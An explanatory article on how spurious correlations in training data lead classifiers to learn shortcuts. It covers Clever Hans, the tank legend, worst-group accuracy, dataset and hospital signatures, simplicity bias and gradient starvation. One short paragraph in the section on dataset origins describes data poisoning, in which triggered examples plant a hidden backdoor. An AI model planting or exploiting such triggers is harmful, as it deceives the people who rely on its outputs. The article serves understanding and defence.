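# How Spurious Correlations in Training Data Create Shortcuts, from Image Backgrounds to Patterns People Cannot See

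## What is a shortcut, and when is a correlation spurious?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from its training data and that works on those data, but is not the rule people wanted. The standard example is a model that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so this rule usually works, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between grass and the answer "cow" a spurious correlation because grass has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow, even though the two often appear together in the photographs.

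The program in the example is a classifier, which takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A feature is any property of the input that might help the classifier choose a label, from the outline of the animal to the average colour of the picture. Developers gather examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, to minimize the average error on those examples. This procedure doesn't specify which features the model should use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

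Developers test a model on examples that were not used in training. In a same-distribution test (often called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), the test examples come from the same source as the training data, usually because developers shuffled a single collection and held part of it back. In an out-of-distribution test, the examples come from a different source or have been altered, so the correlations in the training data may no longer hold. The grass rule does well on a same-distribution test but fails on photos of cows at the seaside.

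### Clever Hans and the tanks

People ran into this problem long before neural networks. Early in the twentieth century, a German horse named Hans seemed able to add, read and name musical notes, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them, sometimes when the questioner knew the number and sometimes when nobody did. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could then produce errors on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still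 until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

The trials were run amid crowds, bad weather and repeated interruptions from the owner, but it does not take many trials to detect differences this large, and the counts are first-hand.

The evidence for the tank story is much weaker. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of woods. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from training but no better than chance on a new batch. Someone then notices that the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and traces none of them to a primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the landscape and even which pictures were sunny. The 1992 version, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, already uses the word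 "legend". *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to find the origin, describes a widely reused image data set that looked like a possible source until the 1992 text turned out to predate it.

The tank story is useful as an illustration, but it is not evidence. It most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting to a speaker, about fifty years earlier, that the speaker's network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. In 1964 two engineers, Kanal and Randall, published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and they reported no such failure.

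### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the effect with an experiment small enough for anyone to reproduce. They trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer correlated with shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, a rule that fit the training pictures as well as the intended rule of classifying by shape.

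At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel.
2. Training solutions, which get the training examples right. Some of these fail on fresh examples of the same sort, which is the older and better-known trouble of overfitting.
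3. Same-distribution solutions, which also pass a same-distribution test. Shape, position and pixel count all belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working when the position or the size changes.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third set but not the fourth. A test drawn from the same distribution as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from a rule in the fourth set, however many examples it has. Testing with shapes of random size exposes the pixel counter, and testing with random positions exposes the rule the network learned, but each such test catches only the rule its designer thought of.

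The scheme leaves much to judgement. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Failure on changed data cannot by itself define a shortcut, because no rule survives every change. Bell and Wang note that if a correlation had to hold under all possible distributions, every correlation would count as spurious. Models also lose accuracy on new data for reasons other than shortcuts. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns programs that detect fake speech, treats fragility as a symptom of a shortcut, not its definition. A general change in the data degrades any model, whereas a shortcut fails specifically when the cue behind it stops matching the label.

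### Spurious for which task?

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) base their definitions on the task instead of the test. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their running example is sorting images of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the task is to classify by the bird, the label's correlation with the water in the background is spurious. If the task is to classify the same images by habitat, the water becomes relevant and the label's correlation with the bird's own features becomes spurious.

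A correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a property of a model trained on that data. In the star and moon pictures, position correlates with shape no matter which model is trained on them. But Geirhos and colleagues point out in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the position shortcut.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. Half of all the photographs show cows, but 95% of the grassy ones do. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation by this kind of gap, here between P(cow | grass) = 0.95 and P(cow) = 0.5. The definition does not depend on whether a trained model relies on the grass. The cow's outline also produces such a gap, so someone still has to decide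 that the outline is relevant and the grass is not.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, try to draw that line with probabilities. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part and the target are dependent given the core part, meaning that the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. During deployment, they are independent given the core part.

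The two definitions disagree about the cow photographs. Suppose the outline always settles whether the animal is a cow. Then the grass adds no information once the outline is known, even in training, so it is not a spurious feature under the definition of Tanaka and colleagues, although a model may well rely on it and fail on a beach. Under that definition, the grass is spurious only if some outlines are ambiguous, say because the animal is far away or half hidden. Under the definition of Steinmann and colleagues, it is spurious either way. The definitions also disagree about a correlation that never breaks. If cows always stayed on grass, the grass would still help with ambiguous outlines after deployment, so it would not be spurious under the probabilistic definition of Tanaka and colleagues. It would still be spurious under the definition of Steinmann and colleagues, because it is irrelevant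 to the task of recognising the animal.

The probabilistic version depends less on anyone's wishes, provided somebody knows what deployment will look like. Tanaka and colleagues describe a case where a feature's relevance is close to a matter of fact. Their model predicts how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the outcome. But it does change some of the numerical features the model uses. A model with all the features reached an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both.

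Most researchers use neither definition. Bell and Wang reviewed how 287 machine-learning papers used the term "spurious correlation". In 44% of the papers, a correlation was spurious because it fails to generalise, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does harm and in 18% because a person would not use it; a paper could give several reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the statistician's sense, in which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. That sense is also poorly suited to prediction. Tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the moon, so a forecast of one from the other would do reasonably well even though neither causes the other.

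Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) say in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. Under their definition, a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and the shortcut is whichever of the two misleads the model more on examples where they conflict. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature. Their broad definition of "feature" makes this result less alarming, since a feature can be any function of the input with as many values as there are classes, even one that people can't name.

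The task-relative definition seems the most workable for photographs, because people can usually say what they want a classifier to rely on but can seldom describe every picture it will be given.

### Worst-group accuracy

Now apply the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" to the thousand photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 100% |
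| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The rule gets 950 right, or 95%, and would score about the same on a fresh sample from the same source. All 50 errors fall in the two small groups, where a group is a combination of label and cue. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, which for this rule is 0%. A classifier that goes by outline and gets 94% right in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 94%. But it makes 60 mistakes to the rule's 50, so it does worse on average error, which is what training minimises.

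Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, write the contrast as two formulas. In simplified form, the average loss is the sum over groups of P(g) × L(g), where P(g) is the proportion of examples in group g and L(g) is the model's average penalty for errors on that group. The worst-group loss is the largest L(g). With a penalty of 1 per error, the grass rule has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1. Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of photographs. The grass rule scores 50% on a test with equal numbers from all four groups and 5% with the original proportions reversed, while its worst-group accuracy stays at 0%.

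In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained models to improve on whichever group they performed worst on. This alone had little effect on large networks, since they could fit every training example anyway. Combined with stronger measures against overfitting, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

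The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is still easy to find. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% on its worst group when classifying waterbirds and landbirds without further training. The worst-group score is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) identifies blond men as the typical worst group on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers.

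The measure is imprecise when a group is small, since each photograph in a group of 25 changes the result by four percentage points. It also fails when the correlation is perfect, which Steinmann and colleagues stress can still be spurious. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the small groups would be empty and there would be nothing to measure. Finally, someone has to suspect the background before they can sort the photographs by it.

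### Cues that people miss

Grass is visible in a photograph, but some cues are too faint to see. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks can use high-frequency patterns, which are very fine variations from pixel to pixel that are almost invisible to the human eye. To find these patterns, someone has to measure the pixels or amplify the differences between them.

People can also look straight at a cue and not notice it. Steinmann and colleagues cite image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags in the pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a similar story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A friend's perceptron, an early type of neural network, could separate Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Leafing through the scores, Minsky saw that one set had a whole note in the bottom corner of each page where the other usually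 had quarter notes. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the pattern that everyone can see such a cue once somebody points it out. Hans's cue was a borderline case. Onlookers who did not know about the head movements never perceived them, however closely they watched, while Pfungst learned to see them with practice.

Some cues are visible only as a pattern over many examples. A single photograph of a cow on grass looks ordinary, and so does a single picture with a star in the top right corner. The correlation appears only when someone counts the examples, 475 against 25. Steinmann and colleagues mention programs that judged the sentiment of a text by its distribution of stop words, which are common words like "the" and "of". Readers see those words but can't tell from a single text that their frequencies correlate with the label. Finding a cue like this means tabulating the data, which requires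 some idea of what to count. The difficulties can also combine. A trace left by a particular camera may be too faint to see in any one photograph, and even after someone has measured it, they can't find its correlation with the label without comparing many photographs and their labels.

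## How do spurious correlations get into a dataset?

Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a random sample of bird photographs would show the two groups against different backgrounds. Steinmann and colleagues call such a correlation world-induced when it is irrelevant to the task. They call a correlation sampling-induced when it comes from the way people gathered the data and does not exist in the world. Their example is a collection in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

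The distinction affects how a dataset can be fixed. Random sampling would break the link between signatures and waterbirds, but it would reproduce the link between water and waterbirds. Weakening that second link requires deliberately collecting photos of waterbirds away from water, such as ducks in woods. Many correlations probably have both origins. Cows often stand on grass, and if photographers also prefer to photograph them in meadows rather than sheds, the dataset exaggerates the real link.

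Some correlations arise by chance. Bell and Wang show a correlation between air pollution and the phase of the tide that is due only to sampling error, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, warn that a model can mistake such noise for a meaningful pattern. Suppose half of all animal photographs include a fence, whatever the animal. With 10 photographs each of cows and camels, the share that include a fence will typically differ between the two classes by almost 20 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the difference is typically about 2 points. More data reliably fixes this kind of correlation, but not the others.

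### Common causes and selection

A causal diagram can show how two things become correlated when neither influences the other. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

In confounding, a common cause, called the confounder, affects both the cue and the label (cue ← confounder → label). Steinmann and colleagues apply this to birds, assuming that a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Habitat and label then correlate although neither causes the other. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from product reviews. If book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, then positive reviews will get more helpful votes. A model trained to predict helpfulness may therefore learn to give reviews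 higher scores for being positive.

In selection, the cue and the label both affect whether an example is included in the dataset (cue → inclusion ← label). Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose each genre has 100 films, 50 of them excellent. If 80 comedies pass the threshold, 40 of them excellent, and 10 horror films pass, all excellent, then genre predicts quality in the dataset even though it doesn't among the original 200 films.

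Careful work can also introduce selection. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, they tried to match the original on "selection frequency", the share of annotators who accept a label for an image. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (2022) points out that this share depends on both the image and the label, so matching on it is selection in the sense above. Classifiers did worse on the rebuilt test set, and a later analysis attributed this to bias in estimating the share.

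A simpler diagram has one path, in which the label causes the cue. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) call such a cue a label-generated feature in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. For example, if a hospital sends its sickest patients to a portable scanner, the illness determines which machine's traces appear in the image.

It is often unclear which causal diagram applies, and the photographs alone usually aren't enough to decide. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) includes a selection variable in its account of cows on pasture and camels in the desert. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) assumes that an unobserved confounder produces both background and label, and explicitly rules out selection.

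The diagram affects what people should require of a model. Veitch and colleagues show that when the label causes the input, as an animal causes the pixels in its photograph, a model that ignores the cue makes predictions that are independent of the cue within each class. Cows on grass and cows on sand should get the same distribution of scores. Scores can still differ between grassy and sandy photographs overall, because a larger share of the grassy ones show cows. In the review example, the text influences the label. If the correlation there comes from a common cause, the predictions should be independent of sentiment across all reviews, helpful or not. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information or leave the shortcut in place.

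### Habits, searches and equipment

Photographers' habits are one source. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros observed that the object is almost always in the centre of the picture and that boats are always on water. Centring doesn't help a model tell classes apart, because it affects them all alike. Water helps a model identify boats unless the dataset also includes many pictures of empty rivers and lakes. Whether a feature is correlated with a class therefore depends as much on the pictures of other classes as on the pictures of that class.

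Torralba and Efros tested how much a dataset's car-free pictures matter to a car detector. They trained one detector on each of six datasets, then tested it on cars from its own dataset mixed with car-free pictures from all six. For three of the datasets, performance was 16% to 20% lower than when the car-free pictures came only from the detector's own dataset. Performance did not fall for ImageNet, which they attributed to the variety of its car-free pictures.

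Keyword searches also introduce bias. Torralba and Efros found that a Google image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. A classifier trained to tell those mugs from jugs that face both ways could use the handle's direction as a partial cue. Torralba and Efros suggest using several search engines from several countries or, better, collecting unlabelled images first and labelling them afterwards, so that the label doesn't affect which images are collected.

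Spurious correlations are most likely when each class has its own source, because anything that distinguishes the sources also distinguishes the classes. The cue may be visible, like the source tags on a well-known set of horse photographs, or it may be image size or compression. Text datasets have a similar problem when annotators favour certain words for certain labels.

Equipment and processing can differ between classes even within one source. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a study in which researchers cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image in several object-recognition datasets. Classifiers trained on the patches named the object at above-chance rates on every dataset. The effect was much stronger for collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100, which shows household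 objects against a black background, than for web photographs such as ImageNet. Presumably each object was photographed in its own session, with slightly different lighting or exposure. A plain background removes cues such as grass, but not these differences. Researchers have also measured links between labels and camera or compression settings in two web collections, ImageNet and LAION, a very large set of captioned images.

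Finally, people sometimes plant correlations on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and gives them a label the attacker chose. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. Steinmann and colleagues also mention harmless uses, such as watermarks that identify a model's owner and datasets built for research on shortcuts. One such dataset is *Spawrious* (2023), which pairs classes with backgrounds in training and reverses the pairing in the test. When researchers plant a correlation, they know exactly what the cue is and how strong it is. But planted correlations may be cleaner than accidental ones, so success on such a benchmark is only partial evidence of success on ordinary data.

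### Naming the dataset

Datasets assembled for much the same purpose can differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using hand-designed summaries of 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising with more training data. Differences in subject explain part of this, since some datasets had more city streets and others more single objects. But when they cut out only the cars from five of the datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

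Later collections were far larger and supposedly more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with YFCC (photographs that users uploaded to Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a general web crawl). They trained a modern network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. The network identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six datasets, its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the three-way task.

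The signatures are real regularities, and a network recognises them better the more examples it has. When Liu and He trained a network to tell the real datasets apart, its accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy. When they split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, the network could memorise up to 10,000 training images per set, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

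It is less clear what the signatures consist of. When Liu and He added noise to the images, blurred them, altered their colours or shrank them, accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces of processing. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a new classifier on each of several reduced versions of the images.

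| What the classifier received | Accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The rows overlap, so they are not shares of a total. But a written description contains no pixels, and the classifier still scored 66.1% from it, so the datasets differ in what their images show. Zeng and colleagues connect this difference to how the datasets were built. YFCC is full of outdoor scenes and people because that is what Flickr users upload. DataComp's makers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which may be why its images contain the fewest kinds of object.

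Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that image size is the main cue. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces that depend on the starting size. The researchers generated meaningless textures and fed them to three networks trained on the real photographs. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, that share fell to between 23% and 26%, and CC became the most frequent answer. The textures had no content to recognise, so this is strong evidence that the networks respond to size.

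Their other experiments are harder to interpret. Passing every image through an intermediate size of 112 by 112 cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%, but this step also destroys real detail. Networks trained only on what resizing removes scored 88–89%, but this residue includes object edges as well as traces of processing. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content without using dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. This probably understates the difference in content, because without labels, the images won't necessarily be grouped by the features that separate the datasets. The written descriptions did considerably better. Most likely, the datasets differ in both content and processing, and a network uses whichever differences help.

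### When a signature becomes a shortcut

A recognisable source can create a shortcut only when it correlates with the label. If all the cows in a dataset came from YFCC and all the camels from DataComp, a classifier could name the animal by recognising the source. Knowing the source would not help if half of the cows and half of the camels came from each.

The link doesn't have to be that complete. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 patients from hospital A, 300 of them ill, with 1,000 from hospital B, 10 of them ill. A model learns nothing about the illness. It recognises the hospital and gives every patient from A the same high score and every patient from B the same low one. A common measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. It can be worked out by counting pairs:

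1. There are 310 ill and 1,690 healthy patients, which makes 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 pairs.
2. In 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
3. In 300 × 700 + 10 × 990 = 219,900 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and tie. These count as 109,950.
4. In the remaining 10 × 700 = 7,000 pairs, the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so the ranking is wrong.
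5. The AUC is (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or about 0.78.

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Its AUC on the pooled data would also be 0.5 if both hospitals had the same proportion of ill patients, however easily the model could tell the hospitals apart.

In their study of pneumonia detection, Zech and colleagues found that real hospitals differ in this way. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined four public collections of chest X-rays in *When More is Less*, treating each as one hospital. Edema, a build-up of fluid, appeared in 26% of the images in one collection and 1.2% in another. A network could also identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using only the central 8 by 8 pixels.

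Compton and colleagues then trained models to detect disease on data from one hospital or two, and tested them on patients from both. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included that hospital's patients. The groups were ill and healthy patients at each hospital. In 37 of those 47 settings, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as one would expect if the models had started using the hospital to predict disease.

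All the models' internal representations contained enough information to identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, but the models did not always start to use that information to make predictions. Adding data from another hospital improved worst-group accuracy in more than half of the settings, and nearly always did so for an enlarged heart, which is easier to detect than pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely less on the hospital when the disease is easier to see, though they did not establish the cause.

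Collecting more data from the same sources does not remove the correlation. With 10,000 patients from each hospital instead of 1,000, A would have about 3,000 ill patients and B about 100. The proportions would stay the same, and so would the AUC of 0.78. The larger sample would make the link between hospital and illness more certain, and Liu and He's results suggest that it would also make the source easier to recognise.

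Changing the proportions helps. The developer could find about 414 more ill patients at hospital B, or discard about 967 of its 990 healthy ones, so that 30% are ill at both hospitals. Discarding data is easier but wasteful. When Compton and colleagues balanced their hospitals by discarding data, the balanced mixture did better than the unbalanced one in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm. It did better than one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45.

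Another option is to use sources in which the strength of the correlation differs. Grunenwald and colleagues planted cues in three text collections by confounding, by selection and by deriving the cue from the label. For each of the nine combinations of collection and planting method, they made two training sets, with the cue more reliable in one than in the other, and used a training method that penalises rules whose best form differs between the sets. When the cue reversed in the test, this method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on data where the cue still held.

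## Why does training prefer a shortcut to a better feature?

A correlation in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but a model may not take it, as the chest X-ray experiments by Compton and colleagues suggest. Models often use a feature other than the one that predicts the label best.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data with 50 features. A single threshold on one feature predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features predicted it perfectly, but only with several thresholds. The networks got about 95% of new examples right. Scrambling the 95% feature lowered their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the 49 perfect features made no difference. Networks trained without the 95% feature reached 100%, so the perfect features were not too hard to learn.

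### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. In the paper's experiments, the shortcut feature is more available than the core feature, which is usually more predictive.

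They generate artificial data in which they can set the two properties independently:

1. Draw a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number is a guess at the label. A μ of 1.28 makes the guess right 90% of the time, and a μ of 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time.
3. Multiply each number by an amplification factor and place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
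4. Optionally, pass the result through several layers of a random nonlinear network. This step, called nesting, makes the number harder to recover.
5. Add the two vectors to get the model's input.

Amplification and nesting both change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Amplification represents a feature that is large, intense or repeated, and nesting represents one that is deeply buried.

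Since both features carry information, some use of the shortcut can be justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each model with the statistically optimal classifier. They test both on 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and give each a reliance score, which is +1 if the answers follow z_s alone and −1 if they follow z_c alone. The shortcut bias is the model's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

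In the main setting, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, and the hidden numbers behind them, z_c and z_s, have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s and is right about 90.7% of the time. The core feature alone gets 90%, so using the shortcut as well adds only about 0.7 percentage points.

Networks still relied heavily on the shortcut. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more amplified one. When the shortcut's amplification was 64 times that of the core feature, they were biased towards the shortcut even when its predictivity was 0.85. One of Hermann and colleagues' example networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with more layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones. Nesting the core feature more deeply than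 the shortcut also increased the bias.

In images, a ratio much smaller than 64 was enough to make a network prefer the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, the square's colour encoded the core feature, and the area of each shape served as its amplification. With a ratio of 4, the network favoured the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds cover a large part of most photographs, which may be one reason they make effective shortcuts.

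### The first step of training

Size matters because of how gradient descent works. This usual training procedure repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose a logistic model has two inputs, grass and outline, and outputs f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It predicts "cow" (y = +1) if f is positive and "camel" (y = −1) if f is negative. Each input is a signal of +1 or −1 multiplied by a size a, and the signal matches the label with probability ρ. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)).

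1. The slope of the loss with respect to weight w is −yx / (1 + e^(yf)), averaged over the examples.
2. Both weights start at zero, so f = 0 and the denominator is 2. With a learning rate of η, the first step therefore sets w to η/2 times the average of yx.
3. The product yx equals a when the signal is right and −a when it is wrong, so its average is a(2ρ − 1).
4. The input now contributes wx to the output, and the size of this contribution is (η/2) × a² × (2ρ − 1).

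The size of the input affects the output twice, because it helps set the weight and the model then multiplies the input by that weight. At equal predictivity, a feature scaled up by 4 therefore adds 16 times as much to the output. Higher predictivity can't make up for much of this difference, because 2ρ − 1 is at most 1. Suppose the outline is always right and the grass signal is four times as large. Grass still gets the bigger head start if it is right more than about 53% of the time.

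In a linear model, this head start can disappear if training goes on long enough. When no choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, the loss has a single lowest point, and the predictions there don't depend on the sizes of the inputs. A cue that is four times as large ends up with a quarter of the weight. Suppose grass is right 85% of the time, the outline is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. At the lowest point, grass contributes ±1.73 to the output and the outline ±2.20, so the model follows the outline whenever they disagree. Stopping training early would preserve some of grass's advantage.

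Extra layers don't change this if they are all linear, because the network still computes a linear function. A nonlinear network can usually fit the same examples with many different functions, and which one it reaches depends partly on which features it learns first. Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, amplification does not affect how sensitive the output is to each feature, but in a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the output is more sensitive to the more amplified of two equally predictive features. The proof relies on an approximation of the ReLU network and assumes that examples within a class vary little, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

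### Simple boundaries

The features in the experiment by Shah and colleagues differed in the shape of the boundary needed to separate the classes, and were not designed to differ in size. Shah and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the negative examples lie below zero and all the positive ones above it, while six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands.

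A network with one hidden layer provably puts almost all its weight on a feature that separates the classes with one straight boundary, rather than on an equally predictive feature that needs two. This holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the simpler feature. In experiments, networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones were available.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, and changing the vehicle had no effect on their output. Yet a network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4% right. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined simplicity bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

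This account is harder to apply to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple, but they built their datasets to make this true. Nobody knows how many linear pieces a network would need to recognise grass or the outline of a cow.

### Starved gradients

Simplicity may explain why a network learns the cue first, but not why it doesn't go on to learn the core feature. One possible explanation is *gradient starvation*, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the term to features that differ in strength, which combines how large a feature is with how consistently it appears.

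In the slope formula above, every example's contribution includes the factor 1 / (1 + e^(yf)), which is 0.5 at the start of training. Suppose the model learns grass first, and its output for a cow on grass reaches 4. The factor falls to 0.018, so that photograph now contributes about 28 times less to learning outlines than it did at the start. Only the few exceptions, such as cows on sand, still produce large gradients.

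Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network with two coupled features. They also show the effect in an experiment with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the crescents slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

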